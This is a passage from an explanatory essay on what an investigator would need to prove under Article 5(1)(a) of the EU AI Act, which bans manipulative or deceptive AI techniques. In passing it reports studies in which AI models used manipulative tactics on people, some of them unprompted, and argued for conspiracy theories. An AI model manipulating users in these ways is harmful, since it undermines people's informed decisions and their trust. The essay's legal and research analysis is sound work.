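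Other tactics are hard to recognise. When people coded the same transcripts for misleading statements, their agreement scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Coders can check a false claim against a reference book, but to decide whether a true claim misleads, they have to judge what it leaves out. They have a similar problem with appeals to fear, since the fair warning and the rare-death story would both count as appeals to fear.

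### What Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires someone to prove

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions on both technique and effect. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a system must meet all of these conditions to fall under the ban.

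To prove the technique, an investigator would need to examine how the system works and what it says. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a draft of the article with very similar wording and favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques. Their definition covers cases where people are likely to be unaware of an attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions. An investigator would have to check each kind of awareness separately, because someone may know that a chatbot is trying to sell her a supplement without knowing that its wording is meant to make her anxious.

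"Purposefully" also raises the problem of intent. In the Google DeepMind study, the instruction to use manipulative tactics would be good evidence of purpose. Tactics the model used without being told to are harder to classify. An investigator could check whether training had rewarded them, or whether the system used them systematically to reach its goal.

The law accepts either an objective or an effect of distorting behaviour, so this part of the case is easier to prove if the developer wrote the objective down. Otherwise the investigator has to compare people who encountered the technique with similar people who didn't, and show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues suggest that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an absence of manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. A quiz could test comprehension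 and the accuracy of people's beliefs, much as the belief-outcome criterion would require. But requiring an absence of manipulation makes the definition circular here, because the investigator would have to establish manipulation before she could show that the technique had impaired anything.

A change of belief isn't enough under the article, which is about behaviour, and beliefs can change without a matching change in behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories, belief rose by 23 points, but the share of people who said they would post in support of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, and that increase was not statistically significant. Franklin and colleagues think the draft's focus on behaviour leaves a gap, because a system could change people's preferences long before they act on them.

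The investigator must also show that people would have decided differently. Suppose 20 in 100 people buy an expensive supplement after a neutral conversation, and 30 in 100 buy it after a manipulative one. If the manipulation put nobody off buying, it caused 10 of the 30 purchases. This would be strong evidence about the group. But there would be only a one-in-three chance that any particular buyer would otherwise have refused, so it would be hard to prove that the manipulation changed her decision. The article covers groups as well as individuals, which makes such evidence more useful.

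The comparison also has to isolate the technique's effect. On public policy, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and had more influence than the cards, but its influence was about the same when it used the tactics much less often. An investigator therefore couldn't conclude from this comparison that the tactics caused the extra influence. The model's ordinary arguments may have been responsible, and the law doesn't prohibit those.

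Of the conditions, significant harm is the hardest to prove by experiment, because researchers can't ethically cause it. The Google DeepMind team measured decisions with small stakes, such as giving up part of a payment, and suggested that low-level harm to many individuals might add up to serious harm to society. To prove significant harm, an investigator would need records of what happened to real users, or good grounds for predicting it. If an assistant used guilt to get a patient to have an operation that was better for her, she might be able to prove that it used guilt and that this changed her decision, but not that it caused significant harm.
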